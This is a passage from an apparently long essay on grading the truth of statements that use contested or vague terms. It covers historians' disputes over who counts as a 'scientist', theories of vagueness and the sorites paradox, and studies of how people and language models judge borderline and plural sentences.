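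Historians also disagree about when science began. Friends of Darwin's *Book review* quotes David Wootton's view that modern science began between 1572, when the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star, and 1704, when Newton published his *Opticks*. Andrew Cunningham and Perry Williams, writing in 1993, put the invention of science between 1760 and 1848. Galileo and Newton did their main work within Wootton's dates, but by Cunningham and Williams's dates everyone in the table lived too early to be a scientist.

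"First" and "founder" are partly honours that later generations award. Textbooks call Gregor Mendel the founder of genetics. In a study Wilson describes, the sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued that Mendel was working on hybridisation as an alternative to evolution, and that biologists in 1900 took over his results to explain how evolution could work. If Brannigan is right, it is still true that Mendel published his pea experiments in 1866, but the claim that he founded genetics is true only if someone can found a subject without trying to.

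### Calling earlier people by a later name

Some historians would rate the claim "Aristotle was a scientist" lower, whatever he did, because it applies a modern category to someone who didn't have it. That objection cannot apply to every new word, since the bacterium *Yersinia pestis* caused the Black Death although nobody who died of it had heard of bacteria. Discover Magazine opens with the line "Before 1833 there were no scientists", which works as a joke about the word but is false under the definitions based on experiment and inquiry.

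The better objection is that the word "scientist" brings in assumptions about how people lived and what they thought they were doing. Shapin warns that no single role corresponded to it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. People who studied nature made their livings as physicians, priests, tutors and courtiers, and might drop their research for better-paid work. *Getting the Game Right*, a 1988 paper by Cunningham, compares science to a game. As *Science is not just a word* (2012) summarises it, a game does not exist until people have created it, and skilled players are the best judges of what it is. If so, Aristotle could not have been doing science, because people had not yet created it.

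Applying later categories to earlier work can also lead to plain mistakes. In an example that Wilson repeats from the historian Thomas Kuhn, Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces motion proportional to the square of the time. Newton had read his own physics into Galileo's work, which set out the mathematics of falling bodies but rarely mentioned forces. Historians often call such writing "Whiggish", a label that Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, traces to Herbert Butterfield's 1931 attack on histories written from the standpoint of the present.

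Yet writing history in only the vocabulary of its subjects is difficult. Shapin himself uses "man of science" for lack of a better term. He knows it is not strictly proper but does not consider this a serious fault. Historians of science also need a modern idea of science to decide whom to include. *Post script on Jardine on anachronism* (2012) reports Jardine's advice that a phrase such as "in modern terminology" can signal that a category only partly fits. Jardine gives no single rule for telling good anachronism from bad, and he wants historians to be slower to rule out whole lines of research as anachronistic.

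Jardine discusses one possible test, taken from the philosopher Peter Winch. As *Jardine on benign and vicious* (2012) explains it, a later category should not conflict with the entire range of meanings that people at the time gave to their activities. Calling Aristotle a "systematic student of nature" would pass, because he would have recognised the description, but calling him a "salaried researcher" would fail. According to the same post, Jardine implies elsewhere that the test does not reliably separate good anachronism from bad.

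A claim about what someone did can be true even if that person didn't have the word "scientist" or the concept. A grader needs to consider the concepts of the time when a claim is about what someone believed, intended or was known as. "Aristotle studied animals as a scientist would" may be true even though "Aristotle thought of himself as a scientist" is false.

### Whether the dispute is only about the word

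In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a way to find out how much of a disagreement depends on one word. The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the word. If they find a sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, and it was part of the original dispute, the dispute was more than verbal. If they find none, it was probably just about the word.

Suppose the two historians have to describe Aristotle without using the word "scientist". They agree that he studied nature systematically and that he did not run controlled experiments. If that is all they meant, their dispute was only about the word, and a grader can mark both statements true without deciding whether he was a scientist. But one of them may think Aristotle tested his theories against observations, while the other thinks he mostly ignored cases that didn't fit them. In that case they disagree about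 what Aristotle did, and his texts can help to answer that question.

The test works less well for words that, unlike "scientist", have no simpler replacement. Chalmers suspects that some moral uses of "ought" are like this, since people who drop the word may have no other way to express their disagreement.

People who agree on every fact about Aristotle sometimes still argue about whether he was a scientist. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), explain how that can be reasonable. In their example, people argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides know that he was a horse and how fast he ran, but they disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses, which matters to them because the word carries prestige. Each speaker may even be saying something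 true in their own sense of the word.

The historians could be arguing about how the word "scientist" should be used if a museum has asked them who belongs in its gallery of great scientists. A grader can check their factual claims, but "we should use the word this way" is a proposal, which she would need to judge by how well it serves its purpose. Scoring it as a factual error would hide what the historians are arguing about.

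W. B. Gallie thought that some of these arguments never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he discusses art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. Each term expresses approval of something complex whose parts people can weigh differently, and each side knows that others contest its use. Gallie adds that the rivals must trace their uses back to a shared example, such as an admired tradition, because otherwise they might just be confusing two separate concepts.

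"Scientist" meets some of Gallie's conditions for a contested term. The Conversation notes that people now covet the title, and the two historians may both take Newton as a model, one for his experiments and the other for his explanations. The word met the conditions less well in 1924, when the zoologist D'Arcy Thompson thought that people who used it had little respect for science. If a term is contested in Gallie's sense, a grader shouldn't expect better research to produce the correct definition. She can still judge a claim under each rival definition and state which definition each verdict uses.

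### Words whose meaning is not yet complete

Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most words for things in the world have "open texture", meaning that our rules for using them cover the cases we expect but not those we haven't imagined. His example is a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. "Gold" is not vague in everyday use, but we would be unsure whether to apply it to this substance. Waismann describes open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness.

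Whewell had no reason to decide whether a machine that plans and runs experiments would be a scientist. On Waismann's view, the meaning of "scientist" in 1834 may not have determined an answer. A grader can still mark ordinary uses of the word true or false, but for an unforeseen case she should give no verdict until usage settles, and she should date any verdict she gives after that.

Hartry Field dealt with a word that turned out to straddle two things. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) he considers what Newton meant by "mass". Relativity has two quantities that could correspond to it. Relativistic mass increases with an object's speed, while proper mass (also called rest mass) does not. Newton believed two things about mass:

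1. Momentum equals mass times velocity.
2. An object's mass is the same for every observer, however they are moving.

If "mass" means relativistic mass, the first is true and the second false. If it means proper mass, the reverse holds, because relativity adds a further factor to the formula for momentum. Field saw no fact about Newton's usage that favoured either quantity, so he said the word partially denoted each. A sentence is then true if it is true on both assignments, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no truth value.

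Under this rule, neither of Newton's two beliefs has a truth value, but the sentence joining them with "and" is false, because each assignment makes one of them false. "The Earth has less mass than the Sun" is true on both assignments. A grader using the same rule could therefore give firm verdicts on most of what Newton wrote about mass without deciding which quantity he meant. The rule fits "scientist" less well, because a speaker today can often say which definition she intends, whereas Newton could not have chosen between quantities he had no means of distinguishing.

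Later speakers may also help complete a word's meaning. Mark Wilson, in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), imagines islanders who have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one come down from the sky, they call it a great silver bird. If they first find one lying in the jungle, they call it a house, and later deny that planes are birds. Either way, they believe they are using their words as they always have.

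Henry Jackman went further in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), arguing that a community's later use of a word can help determine what its earlier speakers meant. If Whewell's usage left open whether Aristotle was a scientist, and later generations settled on calling him one, then someone who called Aristotle a scientist in 1834 may have said something true. This implies that two communities exactly alike today could mean different things by a word just because their descendants will use it differently. Jackman accepts this implication, though it is the obvious objection to his view.

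On this view, some of a grader's verdicts are provisional. She cannot know how dictionaries will define a word in 2100, and it would be unfair to call an AI system negligent for failing to predict it.

### Three rules for grading

A grader needs a rule for judging each sentence, whatever she thinks about meaning in general. She could use the sense listeners would ordinarily give the word, or the definition the speaker states. Or she could mark a claim true if it is true on every reasonable definition, false if it is false on every one, and give no verdict otherwise. This last rule is close to Field's and to supervaluationism, a theory of vague words.

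The table below takes the earlier three definitions as the reasonable ones and applies each rule strictly.

| Claim | Listeners' ordinary sense | Speaker's stated definition | All reasonable definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Newton was a scientist." | True | None stated | True |
| "Aristotle was a scientist." | Needs a survey | None stated | No verdict |
| "Aristotle was a scientist, by which I mean a systematic student of nature." | Needs a survey | True | No verdict |
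| "Shakespeare was a scientist, by which I mean a close observer of people." | False | True | False |

The ordinary-sense rule protects listeners who take a word at face value. It works for Newton, whom Discover Magazine lists among the people most of us would call scientists. But an audience may have no shared view about Aristotle, and a class of historians may understand "scientist" differently from other people. Whewell knew that one group need not follow another's usage. The Information Philosopher's *William Whewell* quotes his remark that a whale is not a fish in natural history but is one in commerce and law.

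Using the speaker's definition makes the claim easiest to check, but most speakers never state one. The all-definitions rule is the most cautious, but its results depend on who draws up the list of definitions. Adding a definition can change "true" or "false" to "no verdict", but it can never change "true" to "false" or "false" to "true". For example, if the grader adds the strict version of the profession definition, "Newton was a scientist" changes from "true" to "no verdict". A critic could therefore deny a system credit for true claims by adding more demanding definitions.

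So the grader needs some way to reject definitions. One way is to check whether a definition gets the clear cases right. Charles Darwin had private money and never held a paid scientific post, so the profession definition excludes him, and most people would drop it for that reason. It may still suit a historian who is studying how science became a career. If the grader drops the profession definition, the verdict on Newton holds even under the stricter version. There is still no verdict on Aristotle, because he meets only one of the other two definitions.

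A grader could also combine the rules. She could use the speaker's definition if there is a reasonable one, and otherwise the ordinary sense if listeners largely share one. She would need the all-definitions rule only in the remaining cases. Averaging over the definitions, as Evans and colleagues do with different readings, would give Aristotle a middling score. A user would learn less from that score than from being told that he meets one definition but not another.

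### Whether any claim could pass

Even if speakers may choose their definitions, a system cannot make just any claim true. The Shakespeare sentence in the table passes on its stated definition but fails the clear-cases check, because a definition that counts every perceptive novelist as a scientist no longer picks out scientists. The grader can mark "Shakespeare was a close observer of people" true without also marking "Shakespeare was a scientist" true.

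A system that supplies its definition only after someone objects can pick whichever one makes its claim true. The grader should therefore accept only a definition that was stated with the claim or was already clear from the conversation.

An answer also has to use the same definition throughout. Suppose a chatbot calls Aristotle a scientist because he studied nature systematically, and two paragraphs later calls Galileo the first scientist because he experimented. Each claim is defensible by itself, if we ignore earlier experimenters such as Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, but no single definition makes both true. A chatbot also switches definitions if it calls Aristotle a scientist in the broad sense and then concludes that he must have tested his ideas by experiment.

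However broadly "scientist" is defined, it is false that Aristotle ran controlled trials or worked in a university laboratory.

### When a model chooses the definition silently

A chatbot that answers "Yes, Aristotle was a scientist" has used a definition of "scientist" without stating it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) address answers of this kind in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They define ambiguity collapse as a large language model choosing one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, in a way that bypasses the debate through which people normally settle such terms. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness and contested concepts such as democracy.

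People and institutions often pick definitions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to do so to be useful. They give three reasons for treating models differently. A model can apply the same choice in a huge number of conversations. Users may accept its polished reply as final, when they might have argued with a friend. And a chatbot usually has no procedure like that of a court, which has to publish its reasons for interpreting a word and can face an appeal.

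Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered without qualification that the installation counted, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the underlying assumption that the word has one correct meaning for a model to give, whereas critics of this practice usually question the model's reliability. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions and defend a choice between them.

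They describe nine risks, from people losing practice at interpretation to whole groups losing a shared vocabulary. Several affect grading directly:

- **Epistemic narrowing:** users don't see the other reasonable definitions, or don't learn that a case was borderline.
- **Normative smuggling:** a value judgment reaches the user as if it were a neutral fact. A hiring manager who asks for the "most qualified" candidate may get a name without learning whether the model favoured productivity or leadership.
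- **Interpretive lock-in:** people reuse the model's first choice of meaning until it becomes the default.
- **Monoculture:** different models all resolve a term in the same way, so users conclude that it only ever had one meaning.

Lock-in complicates the ordinary-sense rule. If chatbots tell enough people that a scientist is anyone who studies nature, a later survey may find that listeners understand the word that way, and the chatbots' earlier answers will seem more accurate than they were. On Jackman's view, those answers may even have been true when the chatbots gave them, because later usage helped make them true.

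Monoculture is a risk for graders who use models as judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of models applied written principles to test scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what would benefit humanity. The researchers wanted to reduce the disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that the principle leaves a real choice open, and they would worry more if every model had agreed. Similarly, ten models that all call Aristotle a scientist may simply have learned the same definition.

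The paper is a conceptual argument with examples from other research and news reports. It does not measure how often models collapse a contested term into a single meaning or how much harm follows. It also offers no test for whether an interpretation is legitimate, so a grader has to supply one, such as the check against clear cases.

As one remedy, the paper describes a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to human policymakers as a borderline case. A grader could adapt this by having the model judge a claim under each reasonable definition and recording where the verdicts change. The claim that Newton was a scientist would pass under all of them, but the grader would note that the verdict on Aristotle depends on whether a scientist has to experiment.

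The chatbot could put the same information in its answer: "Aristotle studied nature systematically but did not run controlled experiments, so whether he was a scientist depends on whether you think scientists have to run them." Doing this for every noun would be tiresome, and if a child asks whether Newton was a scientist, the chatbot can just say yes.

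## Borderline cases and degrees of truth

Once a grader has settled on a definition of "scientist", she can usually decide whether someone was one. But even though people agree about what "tall" means, a man known to be 180 cm in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Philosophers disagree about how to grade "he is tall" in such a case, and their main theories are also answers to the ancient sorites paradox.

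### The sorites paradox

In the fourth century BC, Eubulides of Miletus asked how many grains make a heap. The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for "heap", but a similar argument works for nearly any vague word. For the heights of adult men, it runs:

1. A man 200 cm in height is tall.
2. If a man of any given height is tall, then a man one millimetre shorter is also tall.
3. Therefore, a man 150 cm in height is tall.

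The conclusion follows if we apply the second premise 500 times. Since the conclusion is plainly false and the first premise plainly true, the fault must lie in the second premise or in the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the logician George Boolos's observation that the second premise has implausible consequences as well as plausible ones. It implies that if a 200 cm man is tall, so is a 150 cm man, which counts directly against it. Newcomers may miss this because they hear the premise as a rough generalisation like "people have ten toes", which one person with eleven toes does not refute.

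But if the second premise is false, classical logic implies that at some height a man is tall although a man one millimetre shorter is not, which is also hard to believe. The paradox affects grading too, because a grader who always gives the same grade to two men whose heights differ by a millimetre will end up giving everybody the same grade.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept that the exact boundary exists. Timothy Williamson defends this view in *Vagueness* (1994) and argues that we cannot know where the boundary is. The boundary of "tall" depends on how a whole community uses the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been slightly different too, and nobody would have noticed. So someone who correctly calls a man just above the line "tall" could easily have been wrong, and a belief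 that could easily have been wrong is not knowledge. Alxatib and Pelletier give a simpler version of this argument in *The Psychology of Vagueness*: the cases on either side of the line look the same to the observer, so she cannot tell from the evidence which side a case is on.

On this theory, "he is tall" is either true or false of the 180 cm man, just like "Paris is the capital of France". The grader can't know whether he is tall, so she has to enter "no verdict".

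The obvious objection to epistemicism is that nothing in our use of "tall" seems to put the line at 180.3 cm rather than 180.4 cm. Epistemicists reply that we should expect not to see how use fixes the line, and that the alternatives have worse problems. Williamson argues that anyone who denies that a borderline statement is true or false ends up in a contradiction, much like the one derived earlier from truth-value gaps.

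People who believe in gaps can answer that the derivation depends on what "not" means. Suppose "he is tall" falls in the gap. If "not" means what logicians call choice negation, "he is not tall" falls in the gap too. If it means exclusion negation, "he is not tall" is true whenever "he is tall" is anything other than true. The derivation's step from "'S' is not true" to "not-S" fails for choice negation, and its assumption that "S" is false whenever not-S fails for exclusion negation. Alxatib and Pelletier reply similarly to a related argument, and conclude that it seems strong because it assumes only two truth values at the start.

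### True wherever we draw the line

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. This theory is called supervaluationism, and the ways of making a word precise are called sharpenings.

Alxatib and Pelletier give an example with three sharpenings of "tall", which set the minimum height at 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three, so "he is tall" is true. A man of 170 cm is tall on none, so the sentence is false. A man of 180 cm is tall on the first two but not the third, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

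Compound sentences about a borderline tall man can still be true or false. Each sharpening of "tall" puts him on one side of its line, so "he is tall or not tall" is true on every sharpening and "he is tall and not tall" is false on every sharpening. Fine also wanted to preserve connections between different borderline cases, which he called penumbral connections. If a second man is slightly taller, no sharpening makes the shorter man tall and the taller man not tall, so "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" is false.

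The second premise of the sorites is false too, because every sharpening has a cut-off. But the cut-off differs from one sharpening to the next, so supervaluationists have to say that there is a shortest height for tall men, although it isn't true of any particular height that it is the shortest. Critics find this hardly more believable than Williamson's hidden boundary.

A cautious grader will write "no verdict" for the 180 cm man under either theory. The all-definitions rule gave a similar result for Aristotle, but in that case historians held the competing definitions, whereas nobody thinks that "tall" means "at least 177 cm".

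### Degrees of truth

A degree theorist gives each statement a number from 0, for wholly false, to 1, for wholly true. Suppose "he is tall" has degree 1 at 185 cm and above, degree 0 at 175 cm and below, and falls evenly in between. Then it has degree 0.5 for the 180 cm man. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, gives the usual rules for working out the degree of a longer sentence:

- "Not A" has a degree of 1 minus the degree of A.
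- "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two degrees.

Degrees of truth offer an attractive answer to the sorites. Between 185 and 175 cm, each millimetre lowers the degree to which "he is tall" is true by 0.01. Each step from one man to the next preserves truth almost perfectly, but after a hundred steps the small losses add up and the claim is completely false.

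The rules do less well with compound sentences. "He is tall" and "he is not tall" both have degree 0.5, so "he is tall or not tall" and "he is tall and not tall" also have degree 0.5. Suppose a second man is 180.5 cm and is tall to degree 0.55. In "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not", the first half has degree 0.5 and the second has 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the whole sentence gets the smaller degree, 0.45. That makes it nearly half true, although it should be plainly false, because the shorter of two men can't be tall if the taller isn't.

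Some degree theorists accept that "he is tall and not tall" is half true. People do say "he is and he isn't" about borderline cases. This usage is a weaker defence of the 0.45, since nobody says anything similar about the two men.

Another reply is to change the rule for "and". The work of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz suggests adding the two degrees and subtracting 1, counting anything below 0 as 0. "He is tall and not tall" then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the sentence about the two men gets 0 too. But "he is tall and he is tall" also gets 0, although it only repeats a half-true sentence. Any rule based only on the two degrees has this kind of problem, because the degrees are 0.5 and 0.5 in both the repetition and the contradiction, so the rule must give both the same result.

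Dorothy Edgington therefore gave up the idea that the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. In *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997), she proposed rules that work like those for probabilities:

degree(A and B) = degree(A) × degree(B, given A)

degree(A or B) = degree(A) + degree(B) − degree(A and B)

The degree of B "given A" is the degree B should have if we decide to count A as true. If we count the shorter man as tall, we must count the taller man as tall too, so "the taller man is not tall" gets 0. The whole sentence, "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not", therefore gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. The reverse sentence, "the taller man is tall and the shorter man is not", gets 0.05, the difference between the degrees to which the two men are tall. Under the minimum rule, the reverse sentence would get 0.5, barely more than that rule gives the absurd first sentence.

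| Theory | "He is tall" | "He is tall or not tall" | "He is tall and not tall" | "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | False | False |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | False | False |
| Degrees, minimum and maximum rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Degrees, Edgington's rules | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

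Edgington's rules make grading somewhat less convenient. The grader can't split a sentence into claims, have two people score them separately and then combine the scores, because someone has to consider how the claims are connected. The rules also make "he is tall or not tall" wholly true even when neither half is more than half true, a result that critics of supervaluationism already found odd. In a later paper, Alxatib stays closer to standard degree theory but interprets "and" and "or" so that the truth of the whole sentence can depend on more than the current degrees of its two parts.

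### Why a degree is not a probability

Even on Edgington's rules, a degree of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of being true. If a tossed coin is hidden under a cup, "the coin landed heads" has a probability of 0.5, but it is already wholly true or wholly false, and lifting the cup will show which. According to a degree theorist, someone who knew everything about the 180 cm man and about how people use "tall" would still give "he is tall" a degree of 0.5.

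A single scale from 0 to 1 hides this difference. Suppose a chatbot calls a man tall when all it knows is that he is one of two brothers, who are 195 cm and 165 cm. The chance that he is clearly tall is 0.5. If the grader enters that number, the statement gets the same accuracy score as "he is tall" said of the 180 cm man. Several things then go wrong:

- **Advice to the user.** Measuring the brother would settle the question, while measuring the 180 cm man again would not.
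- **Counting falsehoods.** A hundred statements like the one about the brother will include about fifty plain falsehoods. A hundred statements like the one about the 180 cm man will include none.
- **Penalties.** Under the draft rule that raises falsity to the fourth power, a score of 0.5 brings a penalty of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. That may be reasonable for the 180 cm man. But the statement about the brother has a falsity of either 1 or 0, so its average penalty should be 0.5, eight times as much.

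The grader can avoid this by recording probability and degree of truth separately. For the brother, she would record a 50% chance of degree 1 and a 50% chance of degree 0, and for the 180 cm man, a degree of 0.5 with no uncertainty.

Learning that a case is borderline should affect what a chatbot asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that anyone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that they don't know it is seaworthy. A chatbot that learns from an inspection report that a ferry is borderline therefore shouldn't call it seaworthy without qualification. It would do better to describe the ferry's condition than to give a probability that it is seaworthy.

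### The borderline has no clear edge either

Twilight is a borderline case between day and night, but it is also unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that it can be unclear whether something is a borderline case. This is a problem for any grading scheme that adds a category between "true" and "false", because the scheme then has two unclear boundaries instead of one, and each further category adds another.

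Suppose a grader calls statements "half true" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "mostly true" above that, using labels like those on some fact-checkers' rating scales. On the figures used here, "he is tall" is half true of a man of 180.9 cm and mostly true of a man of 181.1 cm. A two-millimetre difference is no better a reason to change this label than to change "tall" to "not tall". The exact degrees are also questionable, because nothing about how people use "tall" seems to make a man tall to degree 0.59 rather than 0.60.

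Supervaluationists face the problem when they decide which sharpenings of "tall" are admissible. A minimum height of 200 cm is clearly too strict and 160 cm is clearly too lenient, but it is unclear whether 188 cm is admissible. If it is, a man of 187 cm is a borderline case, and if it isn't, he may simply be tall. Alxatib and Pelletier describe one response, which is to treat "admissible" as vague too and give it sharpenings of its own. The same question then arises about those sharpenings, and so on without end.

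Not everyone accepts higher-order vagueness. Diana Raffman notes that people don't normally talk about borderline borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", just as they avoid repeating "know", because the result is confusing, even though it is meaningful.

A grader can still draw exact lines, as long as she publishes them beforehand and presents them as her own convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests judging such a convention by whether it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. For "tall", a line at 180 cm is better than one at 195 cm, which would exclude many men who are clearly tall. If two graders put a man of 181 cm in neighbouring categories, they may disagree only about where to draw the line.

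An evaluator should be slow to call a case borderline, because some questions that seem to have no answer do have one. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends.

### How people judge borderline sentences

If people's answers reflect what their words mean, the theories predict different answers. Bonini and colleagues, including Williamson, published an early test in 1999, which Alxatib and Pelletier describe in detail. The results favoured gaps, although the researchers disagreed with that interpretation. Across all the questionnaires, 652 students at Italian universities took part. Some gave the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In one trial the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, leaving an 11 cm range in which the typical student apparently wanted to say neither "true" nor "false".

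Bonini and colleagues thought the students were unsure where a sharp boundary was. On their explanation, people would rather withhold a word than misapply it, so each group would stay a safe distance from the boundary. The averages are consistent with both this explanation and a real gap.

In an experiment published in 2011, Alxatib and Pelletier tried to separate them. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four sentences "true", "false" or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5′11″, which is almost exactly 180 cm. These were the answers about him:

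| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is tall" | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| "He is not tall" | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| "He is tall and not tall" | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| "He is neither tall nor not tall" | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Students were more willing to reject a sentence than to accept its opposite. While 67.1% rejected "he is not tall", only 46.1% accepted "he is tall". A truth-value gap would explain this, since neither sentence would then be true. If the students had thought there was a fact they didn't know, more of them might have chosen "can't tell", although some people may dislike admitting ignorance.

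The answers to "he is tall and not tall" are harder for an epistemicist to explain, because the sentence is false on any classical theory and a cautious student should reject it. They don't fit plain supervaluationism either. Of the 34 students who accepted the sentence, 11 had marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" false, and 22 also accepted that he was neither.

Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by giving "tall" a strong reading, on which a man must be tall on every sharpening, and a weak one, on which a single sharpening is enough. On their account, listeners choose the most informative reading that makes sense. They give "he is tall" the strong reading and reject it. "He is tall and not tall" could not be true of anyone on the strong reading, so they switch to the weak one and take the sentence to mean that he is a borderline case. The explanation fits the main pattern, but the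 researchers devised it after seeing the answers. The students also saw all the sentences on one sheet with no unrelated questions between them, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference in meaning.

Ripley avoided that problem by giving each person only one sentence to rate. He projected seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart to touching, for 149 students at the University of North Carolina. Each student rated the same sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The four sentences used were "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and two similar ones with "neither".

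Agreement with the contradictions was low for the clear cases and higher in between. The ratings of 76 students followed this humped pattern, while only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions should. The average rating peaked at 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale, but this average is misleading because students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline. When Ripley took each student's highest rating, the mean was 5.3, and over half the students had given a 6 or 7. The average therefore gives less support than it seems to for degree theorists, whose minimum rule makes a contradiction at most half true.

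Some students might have been switching between two standards of nearness mid-sentence. But "both is and isn't near the square" uses "near" only once, and students agreed with it about as much as with the longer version. If changes in context explain their answers, the context must be able to change while someone considers a single use of the word. Ripley defends a theory on which borderline contradictions are both true and false. He admits that he must then explain why the students didn't agree more strongly.

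Two more studies found a similar willingness to accept such sentences, according to a talk abstract from Stockholm University. So if a chatbot says that a 180 cm man "is and isn't tall", a grader should probably read it as "he is a borderline case" and mark it true. A grader who marked it false as a contradiction would be using a reading that many listeners don't use.

These percentages are not degrees of truth. Although 46.1% of students called a man tall, that doesn't make him tall to degree 0.461. Égré models such judgments by assuming that people perceive heights with some random error and compare them with a personal standard. On that model, the share of people who say "tall" can rise smoothly with height whether or not truth comes in degrees.

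### Gaps and indeterminacy in language models

A grader who uses a language model as a judge needs to know whether the model can do more with a borderline case than choose "true" or "false". Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked models for separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, a system that Smarandache devised. Their evidence on vagueness is very thin because it comes from only one sentence, "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall". Four old OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, each rated it five times, and the ratings averaged 0.56 for truth, 0.35 for indeterminacy and 0.24 for falsity.

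In 12 of the 20 ratings, the three scores added up to more than 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache see such totals as a sign of conflict that probabilities would hide, but the prompt had told the models that the scores need not sum to 1. They also compare the overall rate of such totals with the rate expected by chance, which they say is one half. The chance rate is actually five-sixths, so the models exceeded 1 less often than random scores would.

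The same models also rated "The number of stars in the universe is even", a sentence whose truth is unknown. Its average indeterminacy was 0.87, compared with 0.35 for the vague sentence about John's height. When the three scores had to sum to 1, the averages were 0.48 and 0.31. This is only weak evidence that a combined scale makes ignorance and vagueness look alike, because the comparison used one sentence of each kind.

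In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using plural sentences instead of vague words. If only three of five patients improved after taking a drug, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. Linguists call this the homogeneity gap. Adding "all" removes the gap, so "all the patients improved" is false and "not all the patients improved" is true.

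One theory of the truth-value gap borrows from supervaluationism, even though no patient in this example is a borderline case of having improved. On this theory, "the patients" can mean "all the patients" or "some of the patients". The sentence is neither true nor false because it is false on the first reading and true on the second.

Nakshbandi and colleagues wrote 100 short scenarios like this one and made ten test items from each. They asked seven openly available models to answer "true", "false" or "neither". All seven were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading models of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how those leading models would answer.

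The models handled sentences with "all" and "not all" almost perfectly. For mixed groups, however, they correctly answered "neither" to both the plain sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15%. They answered "neither" to 40% of the plain sentences but only 8% of the negated ones, and called 84% of the negated ones false.

Explaining the rule to the models had mixed effects. Yi-1.5 recognised the full gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. Llama 3.1 got worse, calling both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. In 92% of the cases where a model reasoned that the plain sentence was false, it had first restated the sentence as a claim about all members of the group. It then treated "not true of all" as "false".

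People can respond much as the models do when they have only two answers to choose from. In an earlier study that Nakshbandi and colleagues cite, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences about a mixed group. The models' mistake appears only when they can answer "neither" and still don't.

If three of five patients improved, an automated checker that marks borderline claims false would mark "the patients improved" false in one article and "the patients didn't improve" false in another. Readers of either verdict might wrongly conclude that the opposite was true. The checker could prevent this by including the count in its verdict.

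## Rounding, approximation and figures that depend on a counting rule

"France is hexagonal" poses a different problem from "he is tall" because "hexagonal" has a sharp boundary. A hexagon has six straight sides, and France plainly does not. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the sentence in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. He thought it was good enough for a general but perhaps not for a geographer, and considered it a rough description rather than simply a true or false one. A general can use the hexagon to picture where the borders and coasts lie, but a geographer who used it to calculate the length of the coastline would get far too low a figure.

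A grader who has to give a verdict can still use Austin's point by asking what the listener needs the statement for. The same question arises whenever a chatbot rounds a population, a price or a time.

### Loose talk

In *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), the linguist Peter Lasersohn considers the sentence "Mary arrived at three o'clock." He holds that if she came shortly after three, the sentence is false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. Nobody would normally object to it, although the exact second might matter in unusual circumstances. He gives each expression a "pragmatic halo" of things that differ from its literal meaning only in ways that people can ignore in the context. The halo of "three o'clock" contains times close to 3:00, and the word "exactly" shrinks it.

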